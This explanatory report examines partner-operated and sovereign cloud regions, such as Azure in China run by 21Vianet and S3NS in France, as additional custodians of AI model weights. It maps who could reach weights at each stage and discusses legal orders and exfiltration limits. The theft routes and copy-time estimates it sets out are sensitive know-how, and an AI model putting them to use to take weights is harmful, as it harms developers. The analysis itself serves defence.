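# Sovereign and partner-operated cloud regions as extra custodians of AI model weights

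## What is a partner-operated cloud region?

A partner-operated cloud region is a separate copy of a large technology company's cloud that a local company runs under local law with its own staff. The large company, which supplies the technology, is called the vendor, and the local company is called the operator. Azure in China is one example. Microsoft describes it as a physically separated instance that 21Vianet, a Chinese data-centre company, operates and sells. Customers there sign their contracts with 21Vianet. France and Germany have similar ventures that use Microsoft's and Google's technology.

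Partner-operated regions matter for AI because developers (companies that train models, such as Anthropic or OpenAI) often run their models on rented machines. If those machines are in a partner-operated region, the staff of the local company that operates it look after equipment that holds a copy of the model. That company becomes an additional custodian, meaning a party whose staff or systems could reach the model, with or without authorisation.

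Cloud computing means renting computing power and paying for what you use. *Cloudbusting* (Brackett, 2025), a policy brief for the Atlantic Council think tank, describes how customers specify the work they want done, while the provider decides which machines do it and handles breakdowns. A region is a group of data centres that the provider sells as one location. It contains availability zones, which the provider isolates from one another so that an outage in one leaves the rest running.

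A cloud vendor's ordinary regions share login systems, engineers and software updates, among other things. A partner-operated region shares much less with them. In Google's version, the partner also bills the customers, and Google Cloud notes that their usage does not appear in its own console. "Sovereign cloud" is the wider term for any cloud designed to give a particular country or bloc control over the cloud's data, staff and legal exposure. Some sovereign clouds, such as Amazon's in Europe, have no local partner operating them.

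### What the operator does

The operator's staff guard the doors, replace failed disks and install new racks. They may also answer support requests, which can involve looking into a customer's set-up to find out why it has stopped working.

An administrator has wider access through the control plane, the software that creates, moves, configures and deletes machines and storage. When a customer asks for a server, the control plane picks a physical machine with room, allots storage, connects the network and starts the server. An administrator of the control plane can issue many of the same commands for other people's machines, within any limits the vendor has built in. The vendor also keeps writing new software, and someone has to decide when to install it on the live system.

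Google describes in unusual detail how a local company can do these jobs. Its product for partners is Google Cloud Dedicated, which S3NS runs in France. According to Google Cloud, vetted local staff handle everything from physical security and hardware maintenance to administration and technical support, and Google's standard operators have no direct access. The partner alone controls identity management (who may log in, and as what) and the cryptographic roots of trust, the master secrets on which the region's other keys and signatures depend. Local staff also build the software from its source code and deploy it. The partner reviews and approves what enters and leaves the region at the Boundary Proxy, a checkpoint between the region and Google.

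All of that comes from the vendor's description of its own product, but France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, has granted the S3NS service its SecNumCloud 3.2 qualification, so the claims have some independent support. An operator of this kind does much more than rent out floor space and power.

Cloud companies usually explain security with a "shared responsibility model". The vendor secures the buildings, the hardware and the cloud's own software, while the customer secures what it puts on top, such as its accounts, settings and data. In a partner-operated region, the vendor is still responsible for the design of the software, but a local operator is responsible for the people and machines that run it.

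### Why the weights have to be there

An AI model of the kind behind a chatbot consists mostly of numbers called weights, often hundreds of billions of them. Training sets their values at great expense, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

The machine also uses the weights to compute each answer. The chips turn the user's text into numbers, combine those numbers with the weights in one layer of calculations after another, and produce the next fragment of a word. A long answer takes thousands of passes through the layers, one for each fragment. Fetching the weights from another continent for every pass would be far too slow, so the chips keep them in their own memory, with a stored copy nearby for restarts and extra machines.

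*Securing cloud infrastructure for AI* (Brackett, 2026) describes the infrastructure around model weights. Managed storage holds the weights. A serving framework, the software environment in which a model runs, loads them and adds machines as demand grows. Logging services collect telemetry, the records that let staff notice an anomaly or investigate it afterwards, and identity services control which people and programs can access any of these components. Brackett judges that weights are only as secure as the weakest component. In a partner-operated region, the operator may run several of them.

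A developer can avoid adding another custodian of its weights by hosting the model outside the region and having the region forward users' requests. The users' text then crosses the border, which many buyers of a sovereign cloud are paying to prevent. An AI service that promises to process everything inside the region needs its weights there too.

Not every sovereign cloud with an AI catalogue holds secret weights. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and a region can serve those models without a meaningful risk of theft. Google Cloud's *Sovereign Cloud* page lists both Gemma, a family of open models, and Gemini, whose weights Google keeps private. It lists Gemini as a service of Google Distributed Cloud, a product for customers' own premises, which does not show that Gemini is in a region run by S3NS or another partner. A general promise of "AI services" does not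 establish which models are physically present in a given region.

### Four ways to divide the work

Amazon has responded to the demand for sovereignty by changing the staff rules while remaining the operator. It opened the AWS European Sovereign Cloud in Brandenburg, Germany, on 15 January 2026. According to Amazon's *AWS launches AWS European Sovereign Cloud and announces expansion across Europe* (2026), only EU residents operate the region, under a new parent company and three subsidiaries incorporated in Germany. The trade publication Techstrong.it reports that Amazon also owns the infrastructure through the new parent company. Customers can encrypt their content with AWS key-management services.

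T-Systems, the IT services arm of Deutsche Telekom, has a narrower role. Google runs the platform and stores the data in its German region, while T-Systems manages the encryption keys in an external system that Google cannot access and monitors Google's changes to the platform. T-Systems describes two further versions as future additions, including one that its own staff would physically operate.

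The local company runs the whole region in the cases of 21Vianet, Bleu, Delos and S3NS. Bleu is a joint venture of the French companies Orange and Capgemini, and Delos belongs to the German software company SAP. Microsoft calls Bleu and Delos National Partner Clouds and says they are under "local ownership and control", with Microsoft supplying the technology.

Ownership is less clear than such phrases suggest, because a company can own the operating business without owning the servers. For example, the defence group Thales is preparing a new German region with Google. Thales announced that the region would have dedicated infrastructure managed by "a new German entity, which Thales will fully own and control". This most plainly means that Thales will own the entity, but Reuters' *Thales inks deal with Google for homegrown German cloud provider* (2026) describes Thales as the owner of the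 infrastructure itself.

Stargate UAE reverses the usual roles. Under the plan in SoftBank Group's *Global Tech Alliance Launches Stargate UAE* (2025), the local partner, the Abu Dhabi technology group G42, builds a one-gigawatt computing cluster, and the AI developer OpenAI operates it with the American cloud company Oracle. Stan (2026), in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*, relays a Reuters report that the country is replacing the single large campus originally planned near Abu Dhabi with a network of smaller, hardened sites.

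The table is based on the companies' own short descriptions and the press reports above. "Unsettled" means these sources give no firm answer.

| Arrangement | Who owns the building | Who owns the hardware | Who writes the software | Who staffs operations | Who holds the keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor runs the region under local staff rules (AWS European Sovereign Cloud) | Amazon's European companies | Amazon's European companies | Amazon | Amazon staff who live in the EU | Customers, through key services that AWS provides |
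| Vendor runs the region while a partner holds keys and supervises (T-Systems with Google) | Unsettled; the site is Google's German region | Google | Google | Google, with T-Systems monitoring | T-Systems |
| Local partner runs the region (21Vianet, Bleu, Delos, S3NS) | Bleu and Delos: local, by Microsoft's account; 21Vianet and S3NS: unsettled | Same as for the building | Microsoft or Google | The local partner | S3NS: the partner; others: unsettled |
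| Partner builds the site while others operate it (Stargate UAE) | Unsettled; G42 is the builder | Unsettled | Unsettled | OpenAI and Oracle | Unsettled |

### Why governments want them

The most direct reason to set up a partner-operated region is that local rules require something like it. France's SecNumCloud scheme restricts foreign ownership of cloud providers, and Brackett traces the joint ventures with French companies to restrictions of this sort. Attempts to include similar conditions in an EU-wide certificate have so far failed, and eight member states, including Ireland, Poland and the Netherlands, opposed them. The requirements remain largely national, as do many of the ventures set up to meet them. Governments also find it easier to enforce their law against a company with offices and staff in the country. That can benefit citizens, but Brackett notes that observers have described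 local-office rules in Russia and Vietnam as opportunities for state control and coercion.

Another motive is the fear of foreign orders. European debates often cite the CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law which clarified that a provider's existing duties to hand over data cover whatever it controls, even if the data is stored across several countries. As Brackett points out, the act did not loosen the requirement for a warrant to read the content of communications. But a warrant from an American court is still a foreign order to a French ministry, so the worry remains. A local operator is meant to remove the vendor's control, because a vendor whose staff cannot reach the data has little to hand over.

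Providers also sell these regions on continuity. A government that runs hospitals and tax offices on an American cloud wants them to keep working if the connection to America fails or someone cuts it. Amazon says its European region could run indefinitely without that connection, and that authorised staff in the EU would have access in exceptional cases to a replica of the source code they need to maintain it. Google Cloud says a Dedicated region can run for up to 12 months without its link to Google. These are claims about design, and they cover only one kind of interruption. Keeping a data centre inside the border does not protect it from missiles. Ukraine suspended its localisation rules before the Russian invasion and moved essential government data abroad. Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026) reports Amazon's statement that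 drone attacks had directly struck two of its facilities in the UAE.

Governments now have the same hopes for AI itself. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes the project as the first in a programme to help interested governments build "sovereign AI capability".

Brackett thinks much of this effort is misdirected, because location is at best a proxy for good security practice, and separate national clouds cost more, split up threat monitoring and slow the response to attacks. Claudia Plattner, who heads Germany's cybersecurity agency, takes nearly the opposite position. In a statement that accompanied the launch of Amazon's European region, she argues that non-European cloud services need a European instance that is operated separately, both technically and organisationally. The two are partly addressing different dangers, since Brackett is thinking mainly of hackers and Plattner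 of dependence on a foreign supplier.

### Rules for data, and someone else's weights

Suppose that a French hospital uses a model in a partner-operated region to summarise patients' letters. The hospital is responsible for the letters, and it worries about the American vendor, or a court that might give the vendor orders. The region's rules therefore keep the vendor's engineers out and put local staff in charge of logins, keys and logs. That is a sensible trade for the letters, but the model's developer faces a somewhat different danger.

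The weights on the same machines belong to the developer, who worries that someone will steal a copy. It makes little difference to the developer whether the thief works for the vendor, the operator or a foreign intelligence service. Yet the powers that the hospital's rules take from the vendor pass to the operator, whom those rules cover much less. Brackett observes a similar slant in cloud policy generally, where debates often focus on limiting the provider's access to customers' information and neglect protecting it from adversaries.

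The difficulty is greatest when the vendor also developed the model. If Google put Gemini into a region of the Dedicated design, its standard operators would have no direct access to the machines that held Gemini's weights. To learn of a theft, Google would depend heavily on logs the partner keeps and messages the partner lets through the Boundary Proxy.

Physical isolation and staff vetting protect weights as well as patients' letters from outsiders. Amazon says that its Nitro System, the hardware and software beneath its virtual machines, prevents even its own employees from reading what customers run there. Such a barrier would also protect weights, provided that the people running the region could not get around it. But Brackett's warning about encryption keys also applies to operators. Moving the keys to a second company adds another company to trust without removing the need to trust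 the first. Likewise, a developer with weights in a partner-operated region has to rely on both the vendor's software and the operator's staff.

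## Who can reach a model's weights in a cloud, and whom does a local operator add?

The developer sends a copy of the model's weights to the cloud region, where administrators store it. A key system unlocks the copy, and chips hold it in memory while the model answers users. Later there are backups, broken disks and retired machines to deal with.

Different people could reach the weights at each stage. Technicians could do so through physical access, and administrators through the control plane. The programmers who write the cloud's software may have neither kind of access, but their code runs on the same machines as the weights.

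### Delivery and storage

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, rents out access to models from different developers through its Bedrock service. According to AWS, the Bedrock team owns and runs a separate account for each developer in each region. The team copies the developer's software for running and training the model into that account, which the developer cannot access.

This rule protects customers because a developer that cannot enter the account cannot read their prompts. It also prevents the developer's engineers from seeing for themselves who handles their model. If a partner-operated region offered a similar service, the team that received the files would probably work for the operator.

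*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, proposes rules for copying weights. It draws on interviews with 31 experts and describes five security levels. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 3 should stop criminal groups and insiders (people whose jobs give them access), and level 5 should stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. At level 3, several people, including a senior executive, approve each new full copy of the weights, and at most 20 people can make one. RAND offers the levels as rough benchmarks rather than a standard. Its 2026 report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, adapts the framework to protect research ideas.

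RAND would require this approval for steps such as opening a new region. But the approval covers only the copy the developer sends. After that, the developer relies on the region's administrators not to make more copies.

Stored weights should be encrypted, with the key kept in a separate system, so that a data-centre technician acting alone who steals a disk gets only unreadable data. Microsoft also uses locked server racks and video surveillance, and it forbids anyone inside its data centres to log in to the infrastructure of Microsoft 365, its office software service. A technician who can remove a disk should therefore be unable to use the administrator's commands. A local operator can separate its staff in the same way, but its own managers then enforce the rule.

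Network equipment is a slightly weaker point. Microsoft says it encrypts traffic between machines "with some exceptions", so a technician working on a switch would usually see nothing useful.

### Keys, memory and serving

An ordinary server cannot compute on encrypted weights, so when it starts, it requests the decryption key from the key system. The key system checks the server's identity and permissions before releasing the key, and the server then decrypts the weights into memory. Whoever decides which servers are authorised therefore has great influence over who gets the weights. In Google's Dedicated design, the partner's staff make that decision.

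Microsoft's *Azure for secure worldwide public sector cloud adoption* describes how customers can use their own encryption keys, and how a feature called Customer Lockbox lets them approve or refuse a support engineer's access to their data. A developer that rented the machines itself could use both tools, and so keep the key to its weights. In a service like Bedrock, however, the cloud company owns the account that runs the model, and a hospital that uses the model controls only its own data.

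A developer who holds the encryption key must still release it for the model to run. On an ordinary machine, an administrator may then be able to reach the decrypted weights in memory. Confidential computing aims to prevent this by encrypting data while the chips are using it.

Cloud companies also restrict their own staff. AWS says in *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle*, which describes its engine for running models, that employees get access only to the systems a task requires, and only while they need it. It also logs and audits access to systems that hold customers' data. Documentation for Azure in China sets similar rules for Microsoft's support staff, who have no access to customers' data by default and no accounts on customers' virtual machines. These rules apply to Microsoft's employees and do not establish what 21Vianet's administrators may do. They also concern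 customers' data, which may not include a developer's weights.

RAND would go further and, at level 3, prevent even authorised staff from reading the weights directly. Staff would work through software that makes copying difficult, for example by accepting only text and returning only the model's answer. RAND notes that popular tools for finding faults in models don't meet this requirement because they give full access to the weights. This could make urgent repairs harder for an operator's staff.

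### Backups, repairs and disposal

*Sovereignty as an SRE problem* (Beckett, 2026) describes the S3NS service, which Beckett worked on as a Google engineer, as a single region with three zones. (SRE, or site reliability engineering, is the work of keeping large computer systems running.) A model that had to stay available after the loss of one zone would need its weights in at least two zones. Backups might add further copies, perhaps on systems that another team manages.

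Every copy of the weights needs the same protection, because stealing any one of them is enough. RAND therefore recommends that organisations either block unauthorised copies or regularly search their networks for them. In a partner-operated region, the operator would have to run those searches.

Broken and retired disks eventually leave the building. RAND describes discarded devices that nobody has wiped or destroyed as an easy, low-risk opportunity for an attacker. Encryption helps as long as the key is not on the same equipment.

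Subcontractors may also enter the building to clean, repair the cooling or take away old machines. RAND cites attackers who posed as overnight janitors at a bank in London and installed devices that recorded what employees typed. Attackers can also exploit a subcontractor whose staff are honest. Those who breached the US government's personnel office, for example, used login details stolen from a subcontractor.

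RAND's security level 3 requires any supplier whose staff, code or services could reach the weights to have security that matches the developer's own. A local operator brings its own suppliers, so the developer has a second set of companies to check.

### Roles and access

The table lists the roles that could reach the weights at each stage, with or without authorisation. The last column follows the Google Cloud Dedicated design and assumes that the operator also runs the model service. Other ventures may divide the work differently.

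| Stage | Kind of access | Vendor-run region | Partner-operated region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | Administrative | Developer's engineers; vendor's model-service team | Developer's engineers; operator's administrators |
| Storage | Administrative and physical | Vendor's storage administrators; its technicians, who can reach encrypted disks | Operator's storage administrators; its technicians, who can reach encrypted disks |
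| Release of the key | Administrative | Vendor's identity and key administrators; the developer, if it holds the key | Operator's identity and key administrators; the developer, if it holds the key |
| Loading and serving | Administrative | Vendor's engineers | Operator's administrators; vendor's engineers when they give supervised help |
| Backup | Administrative and physical | Vendor's backup administrators and technicians | Operator's backup administrators and technicians |
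| Repair and disposal | Physical | Vendor's technicians and subcontractors | Operator's technicians and subcontractors |
| Updates, at any time | Through software | Vendor's programmers and the staff who install their work | Vendor's programmers; operator's staff who build and install the software |

### Replacing a custodian or adding one

A developer that rents machines from a vendor has already accepted one outside custodian. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* quotes OpenAI as saying in October 2023 that it did not distribute its proprietary, unreleased weights outside OpenAI and "our technology partner Microsoft". Two companies therefore had, or could have had, access to such weights.

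If a developer placed a model in a region like the one S3NS runs, the operator would take over most of the daily work from the vendor. But Beckett notes that Google still gives limited, supervised help, and that deep changes come from the people who wrote the code. The vendor would therefore keep a route to the weights through software updates.

The vendor's remaining route to the weights is harder to use than an administrator's. A malicious programmer at the vendor would have to get a code change past colleagues and then past the operator's staff, and the stolen data would have to leave through a network that the operator runs.

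Attacks through suppliers do succeed, though. RAND cites the SolarWinds hack, which affected Microsoft, Intel and the Pentagon. An operator would also struggle to inspect everything it receives, because a cloud of this kind is too large for any one person to understand fully. The operator's own builders also gain some power over the software, because they could alter it while turning source code into a running program.

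Even if the operator's staff completely replaced the vendor's, they would do so only for the copy in the operator's region. A developer that puts its model in a French region will probably keep it in the vendor's ordinary regions too, where the vendor's staff would still look after it. If Google placed Gemini in a partner-operated region, the number of companies with access to Gemini's weights in Google's clouds would rise from one to two.

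A small, carefully vetted local team could be safer than a large global one, so an extra custodian does not always mean more risk for a particular copy. The experts RAND interviewed generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk, but disagreed about how much the number of people with access matters. Some thought weights could not be secure unless at most a few dozen people had authorised access, while others considered such a reduction unnecessary or impractical.

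Much of that risk comes from people who mean no harm, as RAND also points out, and a new operator has many chances to make mistakes. Beckett recalls that Google's written procedures assumed knowledge the partner's staff did not yet have, and that there was no single reliable list of tools for on-call engineers. His team prepared by taking the same alerts the partner would later receive and reporting what was missing. He mentions no security failure, and the rehearsals must have removed some of the danger. Still, the partner's engineers have to run a very large system without daily contact with the people who built it, and they may have to bring the vendor back in when they cannot solve a problem.

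Level 4, one of RAND's stricter security levels, should stop most ordinary operations by leading state hackers. It bars third parties from all access to the weights and to the protected machines that hold them. A local operator or ordinary cloud vendor that administers those machines could hardly comply unless the hardware kept its staff out.

### Orders from a second government

A government may be able to get the weights by ordering a company to hand them over, without needing a hacker or a dishonest employee. RAND treats access that an organisation's own leaders approve as a separate route. Its example is Carnivore, a tool the FBI used around 2000 to monitor internet use under court authorisation. RAND also notes that governments may place legal demands on suppliers or make secret agreements with them.

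The usual protections against insiders do little when their employer has accepted a legal order. A rule that two employees must approve each access relies on one of them refusing an improper request, but here both may approve the access in good faith. Background checks do not help either, because the staff are doing their jobs. Limiting what the company can reach does help, because it cannot hand over a key it has never held.

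A local operator increases the weights' exposure to legal orders because it answers to its own country's courts and officials. For instance, Microsoft describes 21Vianet as the official legal operating entity for Azure's Chinese region, so a Chinese order about the region would most naturally go to 21Vianet.

Even without a local operator, a government can send police or soldiers into a vendor's data centre on its territory. According to RAND, Myanmar's military sent armed soldiers into data centres across the country on the day of the 2021 coup. But people who seize a building may find mostly encrypted disks and locked accounts, whereas an order to a local operator reaches the staff who hold the keys and passwords.

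The vendor's government could still reach the weights by ordering the vendor to change an update, although the operator might notice the change and refuse to install it. Sovereign clouds exist partly to provide that defence. If a developer and its vendor share a home country, a local operator offers the developer some protection from its own government but also exposes it to the operator's government.

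The cases above show that states use such methods, but none involved model weights, so they do not show how often a state would use them against an AI developer. RAND warns that its levels understate the difficulty for organisations in countries whose intelligence services have a history of operating against domestic targets. A developer could reasonably apply the same warning to the country where its operator is based.

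### How long a terabyte takes to leave

Someone who reaches the weights still has to get them out of the data centre, and a limit on outbound traffic can make that slow. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) notes that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, whatever method they used.

A hypothetical model with a trillion one-byte weights takes up one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. Copying it out of the region would take about 2.2 hours at one gigabit per second and about 9 days at ten megabits per second. A thief could finish overnight at the faster speed, but the slower speed would give the region's staff more than a week to notice, provided someone was monitoring.

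These times overstate how long a theft would take. A thief could store each weight in four bits instead of eight, which would halve the time, and still have a model that works fairly well. In some models, only part of the network handles each piece of text, and a quarter of the weights might give a thief dangerous capabilities. RAND therefore advises defenders to assume that a thief needs to copy at most a tenth of the model's full size. Copying a tenth would take about 22 hours instead of 9 days.

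RAND's level 4 has a far tighter limit. The data leaving the protected machines in a year should total no more than a small share of the size of the weights, and RAND suggests 5 percent. The hypothetical model's machines could then send out 50 gigabytes a year, so a complete copy would take 20 years. But that averages only about 13 kilobits per second, or some 260 words of uncompressed English per second for all users together, and a popular chatbot would need much more.

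The experts RAND consulted argued heatedly about this trade-off. Some believed limits could work without much harm to legitimate users, and others thought them ineffective and very costly. Compression may ease the problem, because text compresses much more easily than weights. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* also suggests a more radical design in which the most capable model gives only very short answers to questions from a weaker model, which then writes the full text for the user.

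Some developers already use limits of this kind. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes Anthropic's preliminary controls on data leaving the systems that hold its weights. Anthropic expected later versions to make it very difficult to take the weights out before anyone noticed. The company also requires "equivalent" security from partners that host its models. Its examples include access approval and audit logs but not bandwidth limits. The list may be incomplete, so partners may still have such limits.

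In a partner-operated region, the operator would normally run the routers, firewalls and cables that enforce a limit. An employee who can set a limit in software can usually raise it too. RAND prefers hardware limits, such as low-capacity cables, but the operator also employs the technicians who could replace a cable. These limits therefore help against an outside hacker or an employee with no control over the network. They offer much less protection if the operator's management decides to remove them, or if a government orders it to. To check a limit independently, the developer would need its own equipment on the line or traffic records it could trust.

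A bandwidth limit also doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a portable drive. To prevent that, RAND's level 4 requires a ban on phones, laptops and memory sticks near the machines, a record of every entry, and guards who stop even two employees from entering together without further approval. RAND doubts that standard cloud services can isolate weights to the degree this level requires, although it thinks "a more boutique service" might. A partner-operated region is smaller and more separate than an ordinary one, but the developer would still need further barriers between its weights and the operator's staff.

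## How is Azure in China run, and who controls access to it?

Azure in China opened fully in March 2014, which makes it the oldest large partner-operated region. Shanghai Blue Cloud Technology runs and sells the service. Microsoft describes Blue Cloud as a wholly owned subsidiary of Beijing 21Vianet Broadband Data Center, and the name "21Vianet" commonly refers to both. Their parent group, VNET, operates in more than 30 Chinese cities, and its customers include government entities.

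Blue Cloud holds a licence from Microsoft's Chinese subsidiary to use Azure technology for this purpose, according to 21Vianet's *Azure China Marketplace Publisher Agreement*. Microsoft's *Azure Go China Playbook*, a guide for customers, calls the sites in northern and eastern China "21Vianet's data centers". This suggests that the buildings are 21Vianet's, but it does not establish who owns the servers inside them.

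### How separate the region is

Microsoft lists a separate login service, administration website and storage addresses for the region. The region also has its own Key Vault, the Azure service that holds customers' encryption keys, so a developer that stored the key to its weights there would be keeping it in a service that 21Vianet operates.

Customers can manage their machines in the region from anywhere in the world, so a developer's engineers would not have to move to China. But the customer must be a legal entity in mainland China. A foreign company without a mainland entity can go through a reseller. In *The Complete Guide to Microsoft Azure China*, AppInChina offers to deploy a client's services under its own Chinese entity and to agree beforehand on who gets administrator access. A developer that accepted such an offer would have to trust the reseller as well as 21Vianet and Microsoft.

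### From agreement to licence

Microsoft signed an agreement with Shanghai's city government in November 2012, under which 21Vianet would operate a cloud platform based on Microsoft's technology. That date comes from 环球网's *角逐中国云计算市场 世纪互联蓝云究竟靠什么*, a promotional article from 2016. A limited preview followed in June 2013, as China Economic Review reported at the time, and the full launch came nine months later. Microsoft said in its launch announcement that 21Vianet had served more than 3,000 customers in China.

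21Vianet's cloud operations team has more than 400 people, according to the same promotional article. The strictest of RAND's experts would tolerate only a few dozen people with access, but many of the 400 may never have been able to access a customer's machine.

Microsoft does not run the region itself because of Chinese licensing rules. A cloud provider needs a telecommunications permit, and Microsoft tells customers that only locally registered companies with less than 50 percent foreign investment can apply for one. Yang reports in *Microsoft, 21Vianet Extend China Cloud Partnership* that a 2017 policy went further, requiring that Chinese companies operate cloud services in the country and that foreign firms find a qualified domestic partner. 21Vianet obtained the new type of licence in August 2017, according to Microsoft, and the two companies extended their partnership the following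 year.

These rules limit foreign companies' role in operations more effectively than they limit foreign investment. *Red Cloud Rising*, a report written for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress, says that in the early 2010s 21Vianet had a Cayman Islands parent company listed on NASDAQ, an arrangement designed to avoid the ownership restrictions. The report also says that the partnership operates with the approval of Shanghai's government, which might therefore oversee it.

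### Who controls the software

When the commission's report came out, 21Vianet ran finished programs it received from Microsoft and did not have Azure's source code, the human-readable version of the software. S3NS in France, which builds its software from source code, has much more control over its region.

An operator without the source code cannot easily check what an update does, so Microsoft could probably reach the machines through its software more easily in China than Google can in France. Lacking the source code also makes it harder for a dishonest operator to alter the cloud's software unnoticed. The commission's report is more than a decade old and may no longer describe the arrangement accurately.

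The report warns that skilled analysts in China could reverse-engineer the finished programs to learn how Azure works. They might then copy it or find weaknesses that also exist in Microsoft's data centres elsewhere. Stolen model weights would be easier to exploit, because a thief could use them and train them further without reverse-engineering them.

### When Microsoft's engineers get in

Microsoft states in its playbook that it has no access to customer data that 21Vianet hosts in mainland China. According to the same playbook, "a senior after-sales engineer from the technology licensor" (Microsoft) will answer requests from customers with an enterprise support plan.

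The two statements are compatible if Microsoft's engineer works only from what the customer sends or shows on a screen. That is enough to solve many problems. But a fault deep in the storage system might require more, and then someone would have to give the engineer access or carry out the engineer's instructions.

On the documentation site for Azure in China, Microsoft says its staff can get "just-in-time" access, meaning temporary permission for a particular task, when a support case requires it. Microsoft's own corporate login system controls this permission, and staff must use secure consoles and multi-factor authentication.

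These rules are hard to reconcile with Microsoft's claim that it has no access to the region. The page never mentions 21Vianet and reads like a description of Microsoft's global cloud, so Microsoft may have republished the global text on the Chinese site without adapting it. In that case, the page is not reliable evidence about the Chinese region. If the text does apply there, Microsoft's claim means that it has no access by default.

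Neither document identifies anyone at 21Vianet who approves a visit by a Microsoft engineer, watches the session or can end it. 21Vianet may publish rules on this in its Trust Center, where Microsoft sends customers for compliance details. A developer would still want the rules in a contract, and would need to know whether the 21Vianet employee who supervises a Microsoft engineer can also read the engineer's screen.

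21Vianet's staff are the larger group of potential custodians. The playbook promises that 21Vianet restricts its employees' and subcontractors' access to customer data and binds the subcontractors by contract. It doesn't state how many people have access or how access is granted. Like Microsoft's rules for its own staff, the promise covers customer data, which may not include a developer's weights.

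### Audits of the region

Microsoft's *Azure in China datacenters* lists the region's certificates. They include ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, and SOC 1, 2 and 3 reports, in which outside accountants examine a service company's internal controls.

Microsoft reports that Azure in China also has a level 3 rating under the country's classified protection scheme, given by an assessor authorised by the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. Customers can download the certificates and reports from 21Vianet's compliance centre after signing in.

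Microsoft does not say who commissions the audits. Service companies normally order SOC reports on themselves, so 21Vianet probably commissioned and paid for those, and it also distributes them. This is common across the industry, but it means the developer does not choose what the auditors test. A rating from a police-approved assessor is useful evidence about defences against hackers, but it is unlikely to show how the operator would respond to the police.

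### What Chinese law can require

Three laws matter most for what a Chinese agency could order 21Vianet to do. The table separates the duties written in these laws from inferences about model weights, which none of the provisions mentions.

| Law | Duty in the text | Inference about weights |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Law (in force since 2017) | Network operators must give technical support and assistance to police and state security agencies that are protecting national security or investigating crimes | An agency could ask 21Vianet to unlock a server or copy a disk |
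| Data Security Law (2021) | Organisations must cooperate when those agencies obtain data for the same purposes, under strict approval procedures; nobody may give data stored in China to foreign courts or police without official approval | Weights are data in the ordinary sense, so an agency could demand them; a developer might struggle to obtain 21Vianet's logs for a lawsuit abroad |
| National Intelligence Law (2017) | Organisations and citizens must support and cooperate with national intelligence work in accordance with law, and keep secret what they learn of it | 21Vianet might have to help without telling Microsoft or the developer |

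The secrecy duty may be the most troubling for a developer. An honest operator can tell the developer about an ordinary theft, but its staff may be forbidden to disclose copying done under a secret order. The developer would then have to detect the copying with its own tools.

The extent of these duties is debatable. The National Intelligence Law requires cooperation "in accordance with law", which can be read as a real limit or as a formality. The commission's report concludes that the government could at any time demand virtually anything under 21Vianet's control. It cites congressional hearings about the Chinese equipment maker Huawei and a State Security Law that let officials inspect an organisation's communications equipment. China replaced that law with a Counter-Espionage Law in late 2014. The report gives no example of the government making such a demand of 21Vianet.

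The report does contain some evidence that China's intelligence service takes an interest in foreign cloud business. In the early 2010s the city of Chongqing planned a special zone where foreign companies could use cloud services outside the usual internet censorship. The Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian foreign-intelligence agency, took part in the approval process and wrote to the city that it would provide "leading guidance and corresponding requirements". The zone never opened and had no connection with 21Vianet. The report advises American companies to ask any prospective Chinese cloud partner whether the ministry has an oversight role.

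Some of 21Vianet's legal duties as operator are public. It must verify its business customers' identities. Customers that put a website online must also file details with the police within 30 days, and Microsoft warns that 21Vianet may suspend those that don't. This is weak evidence about model weights, but it shows that 21Vianet routinely enforces Chinese rules on customers that use Microsoft's technology.

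Chinese law also limits what data may leave the country. Operators of critical infrastructure must store in China any personal information and "important data" that they collect or generate there, and they must pass a government assessment before exporting it. Microsoft's guidance, last updated in January 2023, relies on a draft definition of important data as anything whose leak or misuse may endanger national security or public interests. Weights that a developer trained abroad and copied into the region seem to fall outside this rule because they were not generated in China. But if a Chinese power company trained the model further on its own records, the new weights might count as important data, and the developer could need official permission to take them out of China.

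### Amazon and Apple in China

Amazon has a similar arrangement with two Chinese companies. Sinnet operates the AWS region in Beijing, and Ningxia Western Cloud Data Technology (NWCD) operates one in Ningxia, in northern China. *State of the China Cloud* (O'Hara, 2014) quotes an early trade report that already names Sinnet as a partner. According to China Economic Review, Amazon supplied the software at that stage and its partners supplied data centres and bandwidth.

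In 2017 Sinnet agreed to buy physical infrastructure for the Beijing service from Amazon for up to two billion yuan, then about 300 million dollars. Amazon kept the intellectual property and said Chinese law barred foreign companies from owning or operating certain cloud technology. Such a sale gives the operator the machines, so if a disk held a developer's weights, Sinnet would own the disk and the developer would still own the weights.

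Apple's iCloud is an example of the dispute over keys. In February 2018, Apple handed over operation of iCloud for mainland Chinese accounts to Guizhou-Cloud Big Data, a company owned by the Guizhou provincial government. Apple also began storing the encryption keys for those accounts in China, but said that it alone controlled them.

Nicas, Zhong and Wakabayashi (2021) drew on internal Apple documents and interviews with employees for the New York Times investigation *Censorship, Surveillance and Profits*. They reported that Chinese state employees physically managed the computers, that the encryption keys were in the same data centres as the data they protected, and that Apple had given up the encryption technology it used elsewhere because China would not allow it. Apple replied that it had never compromised the security of its users or their data, that it still controlled the keys, and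 that its encryption in China was more advanced than in other countries.

Apple and the Times could both be right about the keys, since a company can control a key through software while someone else looks after the machine that holds it. They disagree about whether that control would hold if people at the data center made a determined effort to get the keys. A developer with weights in a Chinese region would face the same question, but a single successful attempt could be enough to steal the whole model.

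### Which AI models are in the region

Microsoft and OpenAI have apparently decided not to take that risk. According to *Microsoft makes big AI inroads in China by selling OpenAI models*, a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times in June 2026, TikTok's owner ByteDance was on track to spend more than $1 billion a year on Microsoft's AI and cloud services, largely to use OpenAI's models. Ant Group, Meituan and Tencent were also significant customers.

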